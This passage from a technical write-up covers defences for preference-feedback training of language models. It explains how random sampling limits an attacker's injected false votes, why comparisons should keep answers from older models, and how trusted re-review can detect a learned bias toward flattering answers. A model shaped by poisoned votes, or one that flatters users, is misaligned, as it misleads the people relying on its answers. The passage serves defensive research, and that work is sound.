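Training on a random sample of the feedback also keeps an attacker from controlling which votes the model sees. If 200 false votes arrive among a million and the developer uses 1% of them, about two get through. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme rely on the same effect in their slow layers. But sampling also cuts the honest labels to about 10,000, which raises the honest part of the bound from 0.10 to 1.00 per round in the example above. It doesn't change the share of bad labels, so it helps against targeted attacks but not against bias.

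Comparisons should keep including answers from earlier models, so that honest users have a chance to vote for an answer the current model no longer gives because of false labels. Chen and colleagues always include an answer from the reference model, and Feng and Fu's analysis supports using an older version of the model.

Detecting systematic bias requires evidence from outside the feedback. In the flattery example, users chose the flattering answer 55% of the time when it deserved to win 45% of the time. If trusted reviewers judged 400 of those pairs again, they would pick it about 180 times, compared with 220 for the users, a difference of four standard errors. This check helps only if the reviewers don't share the bias and the developer acts on what they find.
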